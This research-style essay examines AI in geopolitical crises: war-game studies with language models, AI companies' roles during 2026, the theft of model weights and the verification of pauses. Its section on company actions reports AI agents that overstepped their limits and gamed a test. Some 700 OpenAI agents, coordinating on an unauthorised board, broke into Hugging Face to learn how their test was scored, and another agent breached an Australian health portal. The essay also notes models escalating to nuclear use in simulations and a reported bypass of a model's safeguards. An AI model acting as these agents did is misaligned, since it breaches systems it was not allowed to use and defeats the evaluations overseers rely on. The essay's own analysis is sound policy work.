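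George Mason University adapted a Stanford war game about a Taiwan crisis in December 2023, and the results gave a different impression. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes one game in which a human team and GPT-4 separately advised the American side. The humans threatened force, used cyberattacks and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade, while GPT-4 mostly tried to calm the crisis. China backed down when the humans were advising, but when GPT-4 was, it attacked two Taiwanese island groups in preparation for an invasion.

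The game is weak evidence that toughness works, because the Chinese team consisted of American staff who had heard some of the human team's discussions. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge this, and suggest that the players may have responded as Americans would. The game was more useful for finding gaps in the human team's plans. GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans and a public information campaign, and the human players said afterwards that they would probably have adopted such ideas if anyone had raised them.

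These models are now several generations old, but tests of newer ones have not settled the question. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set three leading models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. Panda and Reddie report that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They suspect the cause is the training text, which contains much about threats and resolve but far less about how to accept defeat. It also contains governments' public threats but few of the private doubts behind them.

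League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point to a different cause of escalation, the aims players are given. In their game, two nuclear powers had a border dispute, and the AI players chose their own aims. They avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version had just a few runs, and the game also differed from Payne's because players invented their moves instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered, and propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out. Designers of games with human players could usefully run the same test, since many of them also tell players what counts as winning.

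Smaller changes, such as the language of the prompt, can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear crisis and varied only the language. Several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use but discussed it when it was presented as a move in an academic game.

### More runs, same player

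Running a war game a thousand times with one model does not sample a thousand different decision-makers, and it does not reveal the model's bias. League and Dawson compare the problem to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which repeated weighing cannot reveal. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) ran 640 versions of a decision about invading another country 100 times each, which produced 64,000 answers. Each answer was a score from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a definite invasion. When Chupilkin tried other models, their average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, so a study that used a single model would have produced a precise answer that depended mostly on the choice of model.

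In the main experiment, strong public support and good odds of victory each raised the score by more than 20 points. A closing window of opportunity made no significant difference in three of the five scenarios, but in Powell's theory, and in cases such as Osirak, it is a main reason to attack. The model's responses may not reflect how much a closing window influences real leaders, or historians may overstate that influence. Running the model more times cannot show which explanation is right.

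AI can still help researchers run more games with human players by reducing the work each game takes. Panda and Reddie suggest using it to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions and search transcripts for patterns. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works for the American military, has connected language models to combat simulation software to save analysts some preparation. Researchers could also test the eight versions of an AI crisis on models before experts play them, to find out which briefings are confusing.

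League and Dawson argue that AI players deserve study for their own sake because leaders will increasingly decide with AI advice. This reason is especially strong in a crisis over AI, when a president would probably have a very capable model at hand. But games between two models cannot show whether a president would take the advice. To learn that, researchers would need to compare human groups that have an AI adviser with groups that do not.

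### The case for playing anyway

Defenders of war games accept most of these criticisms but argue that the alternatives are also flawed. Survey respondents give opinions without having to live with the results, and formal models and historical parallels have other weaknesses. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* therefore calls on governments and funders to pay for many more experimental games now, before a real crisis occurs.

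Schneider adds that predicting the future is the wrong test of a game. At Hoover's event on Sigma, Schneider said that games help people understand uncertainty and the beliefs behind decisions, and warned against valuing the Sigma games simply because their predictions came true.

That is a good defence of exploratory games, but it is less help to a president who needs a prediction, such as whether Beijing would retaliate. Green's results give some reason to prefer role-play to an adviser's unaided guess for such predictions, and an experiment could at least show which facts about a crisis change people's minds. The 80-group experiment would take 400 people about half a day each, a small effort compared with the importance of deciding whether to attack a nuclear power.

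## Events since 2025: private AI companies as parties to a crisis

In a war game, the facilitator can decide whether an AI company obeys its government, but events in 2026 provided some real evidence about whether one would. The American government made a company withdraw two models within hours. But it learned of some important AI discoveries only because companies reported them, and it has not publicly ordered anyone to stop training a model.

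### What companies know first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to move to newer standards that use different mathematics. The companies told the US government before the public and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and are keeping their methods and the exact discovery dates secret.

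The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. But a foreign intelligence service would still worry, because it cannot tell how long American officials have known about them or whether the National Security Agency (NSA) is using them to read foreign messages. China could also switch to safer methods, since the American standards are public, but switching takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish their own switch until the first half of 2027, even after moving up a target date that had been several years away.

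*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. Official announcements that week were confusing. On 2 December the NSA called for the move to new encryption to speed up immediately, but the same day it joined two other government bodies in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true, but even security experts struggled to judge the danger, and the price of bitcoin plunged. The White House and the companies coordinated their 5 December statements to avoid a repeat.

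The agencies' wording could also mislead. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), they wrote that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. A translated summary that left out this explanation would appear to show the American government confirming that its companies had superintelligence, though specialists in Beijing surely know what the term means.

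Companies also hold back models or some of their features. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest features at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Caution is a good reason to keep a dangerous model private, but a rival knows only that it can no longer see the best American models.

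### What companies can cause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

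On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health data portal and reached public and non-public files. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company told the Australian authorities only in September, through a general email address.

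Australia is an American ally, and nobody suggested that Washington had ordered the intrusion. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert, who worked in the Biden White House, argues that Australians would have assumed a political motive if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese company. A Chinese official who found an American company's agent in a ministry's network would probably assume a political motive too.

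Whether an intrusion by AI agents is judged deliberate would depend on its target at least as much as on how common accidents are. Suppose accidental intrusions are nine times as common as those ordered by a state. An intrusion about which nothing else is known is then 90% likely to be an accident. But if 1% of accidental intrusions reach a missile-warning network, compared with 20% of ordered ones, an intrusion into such a network is about 69% likely to be deliberate. Frequent accidents would also let a state send agents into a rival's network and plausibly blame a careless company.

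Australian officials struggled to respond to the incident even though they had no hostile suspect. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that existing procedures suited malicious hacking but not a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the incident was novel, so they did not consider its wider consequences early. The department also found OpenAI's disclosure too slow and badly handled, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had since revealed comparable incidents in other countries. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the Australian government backs all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider compulsory reporting with a deadline.

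A reporting deadline would help only if the company knew whom to tell. If an American company found in August that its AI agents had entered a Chinese military network in June, it could inform Washington, Beijing or both. Beijing might not believe the admission, particularly if it had already found the intrusion and spent two months treating it as American preparation for war.

### What the American government can order

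Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to design a voluntary system in which companies could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified, with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

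Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said the method had uncovered only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company obeyed that evening but called the order a misunderstanding.

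According to the analysis firm RANE (2026), the order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about Mythos that made White House officials worry about Chinese access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, in a notice that Anthropic announced on Twitter (quoted in Willison, 2026). Officials therefore acted within days on a disputed report and reversed the order 18 days later. It is reassuring that they could reverse it, but a missile strike on a data centre would be irreversible.

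The government has never published the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 law as the most likely basis. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used this power to stop sales of chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly. If that is the basis, a foreign analyst could reasonably infer that the US government had begun to treat leading AI models much like weapons technology.

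OpenAI was more accommodating. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, though it objected to this becoming the long-term practice. It released the model broadly after the administration approved in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that the treatment of Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer, making the system voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the restricted release, makes the same argument.

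The rules are secret. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, pointed out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Some terms have leaked. During the 30-day review, a company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

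In September the government seemed to move the other way when six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord promising internal controls and independent audits. Duball describes the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Foreign officials trying to work out who controls American AI would therefore have to reconcile a voluntary framework, a compulsory withdrawal and an accord that binds companies only morally.

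These measures mostly concern who may use a model, but an intelligence explosion would begin with models that a company uses itself. Limits on employees' access might slow research for a month, though they apparently apply only after the company has submitted a model for review. The June letter ended access to Fable and Mythos for Anthropic's foreign researchers. By Anthropic's account, it did not stop American employees from using the models or training a successor.

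### How Chinese authorities direct their companies

The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, notes that the Chinese government can veto any AI product offered to its citizens and control what the product may say. Under rules in force since August 2023, many companies must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public. A 2017 law also requires organisations to support intelligence work. Officials can act without much legal argument. In November 2020 they halted the stock-market debut of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after Jack Ma, who controlled it, criticised regulators.

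Beijing's control over AI research is less complete. The 2023 rules exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that the company had gone back to Nvidia's for training because of persistent technical problems.

American officials may therefore attribute every move by a Chinese developer to Beijing, including some that Beijing did not expect. Chinese officials, used to companies that rarely defy them in public, could easily assume, wrongly, that Anthropic and OpenAI act on Washington's orders. The events of June would strengthen that belief.

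### What companies do alone

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay gains only a few days.

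A rival government would have trouble interpreting such a delay. It cannot see whether the training has stopped, and smaller-scale research continues. OpenAI and Google are also free to continue their own work. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a suspicious reader could take the announcement as advertising. Alpert mentions the same suspicion about Amodei's September call for slower development, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported.

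If a president ordered an AI company to accelerate, some of its best researchers might refuse. On 28 July, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter does not commit its signatories to stop work, but staff have changed company policy before. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company decided not to renew it.

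### Company acts in a crisis

A company could disturb a standoff in several ways, and most have a mild precedent.

| What the company does | Precedent | How a rival might misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | News of GPT-5.6's restricted release got out before OpenAI confirmed it | As a deliberate warning from the government |
| Overclaims | Companies use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things | As evidence of an intelligence explosion |
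| Refuses an order | Anthropic's legal fight with the Defense Department, after a dispute over a contract for classified systems | As a staged quarrel, or as proof that Washington cannot keep a promise |
| Keeps training | Anthropic's research during its postponed training run | As government cheating on a pause |
| Negotiates abroad | OpenAI's Australian task force | As an unofficial offer from Washington |

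Overclaiming seems the most likely to start a crisis, because a company always has commercial reasons to do it. In Two Moonshots, RAND's players had to judge a company that claimed to have AGI while asking for government help. A foreign government would have less information for judging the same claim and more reason to fear that it was true.

Of the things a company might do in a crisis, continuing to train is the most likely to stop governments from resolving it. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to a 30-day pause and one American company kept a large experiment running, in defiance or because its lawyers read the order to pause narrowly. Chinese intelligence might detect the electricity use. The American president could truthfully deny having approved the experiment, but Beijing would expect to hear the same denial if the president had approved it.

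AI companies' contacts abroad could help in a crisis. Anthropic worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before release, and the Australian reviewers want their government to exchange staff with frontier developers. A company engineer who knew a counterpart in Beijing might clear up a false alarm faster than a diplomat. But the engineer could not promise anything for the government, and if Washington later disowned an informal offer, Beijing would be less willing to believe the next one.

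### Closer control and what it would cost

If the American government controlled its AI companies more closely, it could promise a pause and order them all to observe it. At present the president might have to improvise. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and about eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful because Congress had not authorised it. A similar case over a training run could outlast the crisis. A company might well obey first and sue later, as Anthropic's conduct in June suggests, but Beijing could hardly rely on that.

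Control would also make a company's public statements more informative, because a rival would have less need to guess whether a chief executive was speaking for the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, supported the 5 December statement on cryptography with one of his own, and that was clearer than the conflicting announcements three days earlier.

The main drawback of a state-run AI project is that it looks like a weapons project. Classified tests, secure facilities and a list of trusted partners already resemble one. If leading researchers disappeared into a government laboratory, foreign analysts would be reminded of 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing. China's leaders might then conclude that the United States was seeking a decisive strategic advantage, even if the purpose was to prevent the theft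 of dangerous models.

Government control of a company also makes accidents harder to excuse. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for private conduct that it instructed, directed or controlled. Ordinary regulation does not meet that test, but running a company's experiments day to day might. An unplanned intrusion by the company's agent would then look much more like the state's own act. Australia could treat what OpenAI's agent did as a company's failure partly because OpenAI was plainly a private company.

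Congress could let the president halt a training run for a limited time, under published rules and court review, which seems better than a government takeover. Amodei has proposed that the government should be able to block risky training. Conner wants any power to restrict models to come with disclosure and judicial review, partly because a president could otherwise use it to punish critics or favour friends. The present system has many of the drawbacks of state control without the benefit of published rules and a known power to halt training. Foreign governments can see officials deciding who may use a model, but they cannot read the rules or tell whether anyone could order the training to stop.

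## Theft of a leading model: incidents, security studies and what detection could trigger

Keeping a powerful model private gives spies more reason to steal it. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that because outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also held details of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities, which intelligence services would want. A successful theft would change how far ahead each government thought it was, and so how long it thought it could wait before acting.

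### What a thief gets

Stolen model weights work as soon as the thief loads them onto suitable chips. Most other stolen secrets only help a thief make something. A government that steals the plans for a fighter aircraft, for example, still has to build the aircraft and train pilots. RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The weights would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares such a loss to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

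After a theft, the owner still has its own copy, so nothing appears to be missing. The owner also can't recover the stolen copy, because the thief can duplicate the files within hours and keep them anywhere.

The thief would still lack much of what the owner has. An intelligence explosion requires enough chips to run huge numbers of copies of the model and test their ideas, and China has fewer advanced chips than the United States. The thief's engineers would not know how the owner had trained the model, and the stolen model would become outdated as the owner trained new ones.

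Spies could also try to steal the training methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these methods can't be locked in a single file, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Protecting them from the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work, which many researchers would hate.

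### How well companies protect their models

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study and set out five levels of security, according to the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

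An older assessment, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most developers at level 2 or 3 and estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research.

Companies still do not claim they can stop a determined state. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it protected its weights against most non-state attackers, for instance by requiring a second employee to approve access. It explicitly excluded insiders with lasting access to the weights and state programmes that target the company. According to a security blogger's reading of the next report (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), Anthropic repeated the exclusion and added that no frontier developer does better. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but no rival has publicly shown otherwise. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommended roughly level 4 for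 a model that could fully automate AI research, so Google could meet its own standard and still be vulnerable to a top-priority Chinese operation.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the security of the model weights is a main reason for Anthropic's training delay, but a company is unlikely to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) in six weeks. Engineers published the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* only in 2026, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national effort to reach that level.

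### Known cases

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading model. RAND counted one case by 2024, or arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared it with researchers, and in January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked.

The most serious confirmed incident since then involved use of a model, not theft of its weights. In April 2026, according to rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained access to Mythos Preview and had it for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of that time passed before the company noticed.

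The trade-secret cases involve insiders. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Ding had copied the files in 2022 and 2023. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI accused a former engineer of taking secrets about its Grok model to OpenAI, another American company, so a suspected theft need not involve a foreign rival. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* alleges much more direct theft, with help from Chinese security services, but it is an advocacy group's brief asking Congress to act.

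Most public accusations against China concern distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers and so needs no break-in. This is ordinary business when the other model's owner permits it. The Free Press (2026) notes, for example, that Apple pays Google to distil Gemini for a smarter Siri. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory that September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six Chinese companies and said the government in Beijing was "likely" aware, a weaker charge than saying it gave the orders.

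CNAS (2026) warns that distillation bypasses companies' spending on securing weights, and that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's abilities, others can distil them from that developer. But the copier has to train a new model, which is usually weaker, and it can distil only from models it can query. In a crisis over self-improvement, the most important model would probably be one that the company used only internally, so a rival would have to steal it. Anthropic expects better defences against distillation to make stealing weights more attractive, because they close off the cheaper route.

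### From an alarm to a response

A victim would first have to determine whether a theft had occurred. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which makes a large theft slower and easier to spot. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send at a gigabit per second, and more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed. But a large transfer can also be a badly configured backup, and a theft could go unnoticed if the thief was competent enough not to disrupt anything. Anthropic's August report describes AI agents running unmonitored on a cluster with very sensitive resources, which staff discovered only because one agent deleted a large number of jobs.

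Officials would then ask who did it. Investigators used to treat great skill as a sign that a state was involved, but that sign is becoming less reliable. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. Wildeford and Delaney add that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style. Companies may also misidentify the culprit or not report the theft. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages the year before, and that OpenAI, believing the hacker to be a private individual, did not tell the FBI.

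A government that detects a theft early can still hope to contain it. In 2020 Russian hackers spent about nine months inside American government networks, through software made by SolarWinds, before anyone noticed. By then they had read whatever they wanted. The United States expelled ten diplomats and imposed sanctions four months after the discovery, and nobody seriously proposed using force.

Finally, officials would want to know whether the copy was running. A busy Chinese data centre would look much the same whether it ran a stolen model or one developed in China, so officials could find out only from spies or intercepted messages.

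These doubts compound. Suppose officials are 80% sure that somebody took the weights, 70% sure that it was China if somebody did, and 50% sure that the copy is already running if China has it. The chance that all three are true is 28%, well below the 40% threshold in the first example of the rule for when an attack is worthwhile, though the milder responses need less certainty.

| What the victim knows | Plausible response | Main risk |
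|---|---|---|
| Data left, cause unclear | Stay silent and investigate | The thief uses the time to set up |
| Weights stolen, probably by China | Expel diplomats or impose sanctions | The accusation is wrong, or reveals how the victim found out |
| Theft recent, copy's location known | Hack the data centre that holds it | Other copies survive, and China sees the start of a wider attack |
| Copy running and speeding up research | Threaten or carry out a strike | War with a nuclear power |

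In the first days after detecting a theft, officials might undervalue keeping it secret. A thief who thinks nobody has noticed has less reason to rush or to put forces on alert. But a president who kept quiet and later lost the AI race would look foolish, and the company's staff might leak the story anyway.

### Calm in one capital, alarm in the other

Delaney suggests that if China could keep stealing American weights deep into an intelligence explosion, it might never fall far enough behind to need to attack. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay classes theft as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft is a far safer way to narrow that gap than bombing a data centre.

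Delaney also gives the main objection, that China might have too few chips to compete even with the same models. Take the earlier example of a leader six months ahead whose research becomes five times faster. Without a theft, the gap after half a year is 30 months of progress at the old pace. Suppose the rival steals the leader's newest model at the start and needs two months to put it to work. If the rival then has enough chips to match the leader's speed, the gap after half a year is only 10 months. If it can only double its own old pace, the gap is 22 months and still growing. In that second case, the gap would be smaller than without the theft, but the Chinese government would still have reason to fear the outcome.

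The more the theft helped the thief, the more it would alarm the leader, which might cut safety tests to recover its lead, or attack the thief. Burdette and Demelash worry most about a state that is about to lose a monopoly on AGI, and a robbed leader could be in that position. In *AI 2027*, the United States responds to a theft with cyberattacks. The United States could also be the thief, since CNAS wants Washington to prepare to steal China's AGI if China builds it first.

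The pressure to attack would probably be strongest within weeks of the theft. At first the victim knows too little to act. Later it knows more, but the thief has spread the work over more sites. The figures below are invented. As before, *q* is the chance that the danger is real, which here means that the rival has the weights and can use them. The chance that an attack would stop the danger is *s*, and the loss from being overtaken is 100.

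| Time since the theft | *q* | *s* | Expected benefit of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24 |
| 3 weeks | 0.6 | 0.7 | 42 |
| 6 weeks | 0.8 | 0.4 | 32 |
| 12 weeks | 0.95 | 0.1 | about 10 |

If the victim of the theft would lose 40 by attacking, an attack is worthwhile only around the third week. A thief who understood this would hurry to disperse and might move forces to protect its data centres. The victim would see those moves as confirming its suspicions.

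The peak depends on how quickly *s* falls. Files can spread within hours, so an attacker would target the chips, which the thief can't duplicate. If the thief had many suitable data centres from the start, the victim would never have a good moment to attack. With only one large site, the thief would stay vulnerable for months, giving both sides more time to talk but also more time in which they might be tempted to attack.

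Katzke and Futerman argue that an American superintelligence project would face a dilemma. If espionage succeeds, rivals keep pace and the project gains little, but if it fails, they may attack. Extreme security would also concentrate the work in a few places, which a single attack could destroy.

It would be risky for companies to aim for level 4 security and stop there. That level would keep criminals out but let in a state that tried hard enough, and if AI keeps giving ordinary hackers skills that only states used to have, they will eventually be able to exploit the same weaknesses as Beijing. Better security also makes it less likely that an American president will ever face the decision in the third week.

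### The theft of the atomic bomb

The first Soviet atomic bomb was largely a copy of the American plutonium bomb that Klaus Fuchs had described to Soviet intelligence. Soviet scientists still needed four years to build it, because they had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium. Holloway estimates that without the spies they would have needed only a year or two more. Stealing model weights is closer to stealing the plutonium as well as the design, because the thief does not have to repeat the training that produced them.

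American codebreakers working on old Soviet telegrams identified Fuchs as a spy at about the time of the 1949 test, and he confessed the following January. Truman had already decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb when the news became public, but the discovery still made the leading country rush. In March, after officials argued that Fuchs might have given the Soviets a start on the hydrogen bomb too, Truman made the weapon a matter of the highest urgency.

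It is harder to say whether late detection also prevented a war. In January 1946 General Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Proof that Moscow already had the design would have strengthened that view. But the American government already knew that spies had reached the atomic project, because Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with documents showing it. The Western governments responded with arrests and tighter secrecy. They did not know how much the Soviets had obtained, and the United States had only a handful of bombs and was demobilizing its army. Those facts probably did more to keep the peace than the late discovery of Fuchs.

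By 1950 the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, so Truman could no longer undo the theft of American bomb secrets by attacking. An AI company that monitors its outgoing data might report a theft within days, soon enough that a president could still hope to stop the thief from using the model.

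## Verification research: pauses and emergency inspections as ways out

A president with time to stop a rival by force also has time to propose a pause. For a few weeks, each country would halt the work that frightens the other while their governments negotiated. The pause would calm them only if each side could show within days that it had stopped, but neither would want to reveal its training methods or let foreigners near its model weights.

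Verification means collecting enough evidence that another state is keeping an agreement. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this for AI, but few of the technical ones exist yet. In a crisis today, governments would have to depend mainly on spies, satellites and inspectors.

### What governments could check

According to the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a government has to check both that its rival uses its known chips as claimed and that it has no hidden ones. The paper describes six sources of evidence: security features built into chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The last three need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.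 The hardware could eventually provide better evidence, but a cheating state could probably get around it until engineers make substantial progress.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also found that most verification methods need years of development. But they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as a government let them in.

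| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and power use | A large site has shut down | What a busy site is computing; small hidden sites | Usable now |
| Chip counts and cameras | Declared chips are still in place | Chips that nobody declared | Usable now, with access |
| Limits on network connections | Groups of chips can answer users but cannot efficiently train a large model together | Research by AI agents; small experiments | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
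| Signed records of computation | Which programs the chips ran | Anything that ran on other chips | Needs years of development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | A secret project exists | Projects whose staff stay loyal or lie well | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Inspectors inside companies | What staff and AI agents are working on | Projects elsewhere | Usable now, if governments agree |

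None of these methods would find every copy of a model that the rival had already trained.

Showing that a data centre is off is much easier than showing that it is doing something harmless. A working site turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a shutdown soon shows up in infrared images and on the power grid. Scher and Thiergart think power readings from a running site would probably not establish what it was doing if a state was trying to deceive inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore treats cutting the power as the fallback whenever other checks leave doubt. That would be expensive, because the same buildings serve paying customers.

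Limits on network connections could keep those customers online. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, inspectors would leave a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. This would stop a big training run spread over many such groups. It would do less to prevent an intelligence explosion, because AI agents doing research mostly exchange text too.

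Signed records would help inspectors check how a site has used its chips. Each chip, or a device attached to it, would log what it computed and add a cryptographic signature, so that nobody could alter the log unnoticed. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the logged jobs to see whether the results matched, then add up the hours logged. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and its records account for 95% of their time over 30 days. The missing 5% is equivalent to 500 chips running all month, which is too few to train a leading model but plenty for experiments. The reruns would also need a data centre that both governments trusted, and none exists.

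*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes starting more simply, with a device on the cable between a data centre and the outside world that would record all traffic for later checks. The design is still schematic. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years, which is quick for arms control but far too slow for a crisis that has already begun.

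Interviews could begin in the first week. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, few enough for inspectors to question a good sample. He also suggests paying whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does, and offering asylum to their families. Whistleblowers would probably reveal more about American projects than Chinese ones, because American AI workers already criticise their employers in public, while a Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project would risk a long prison sentence.

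### Hidden chips and small experiments

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of computing power. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s needs coolers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and the equivalent of 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

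These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state tries to, researchers think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Public records link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Researchers could probably trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites.

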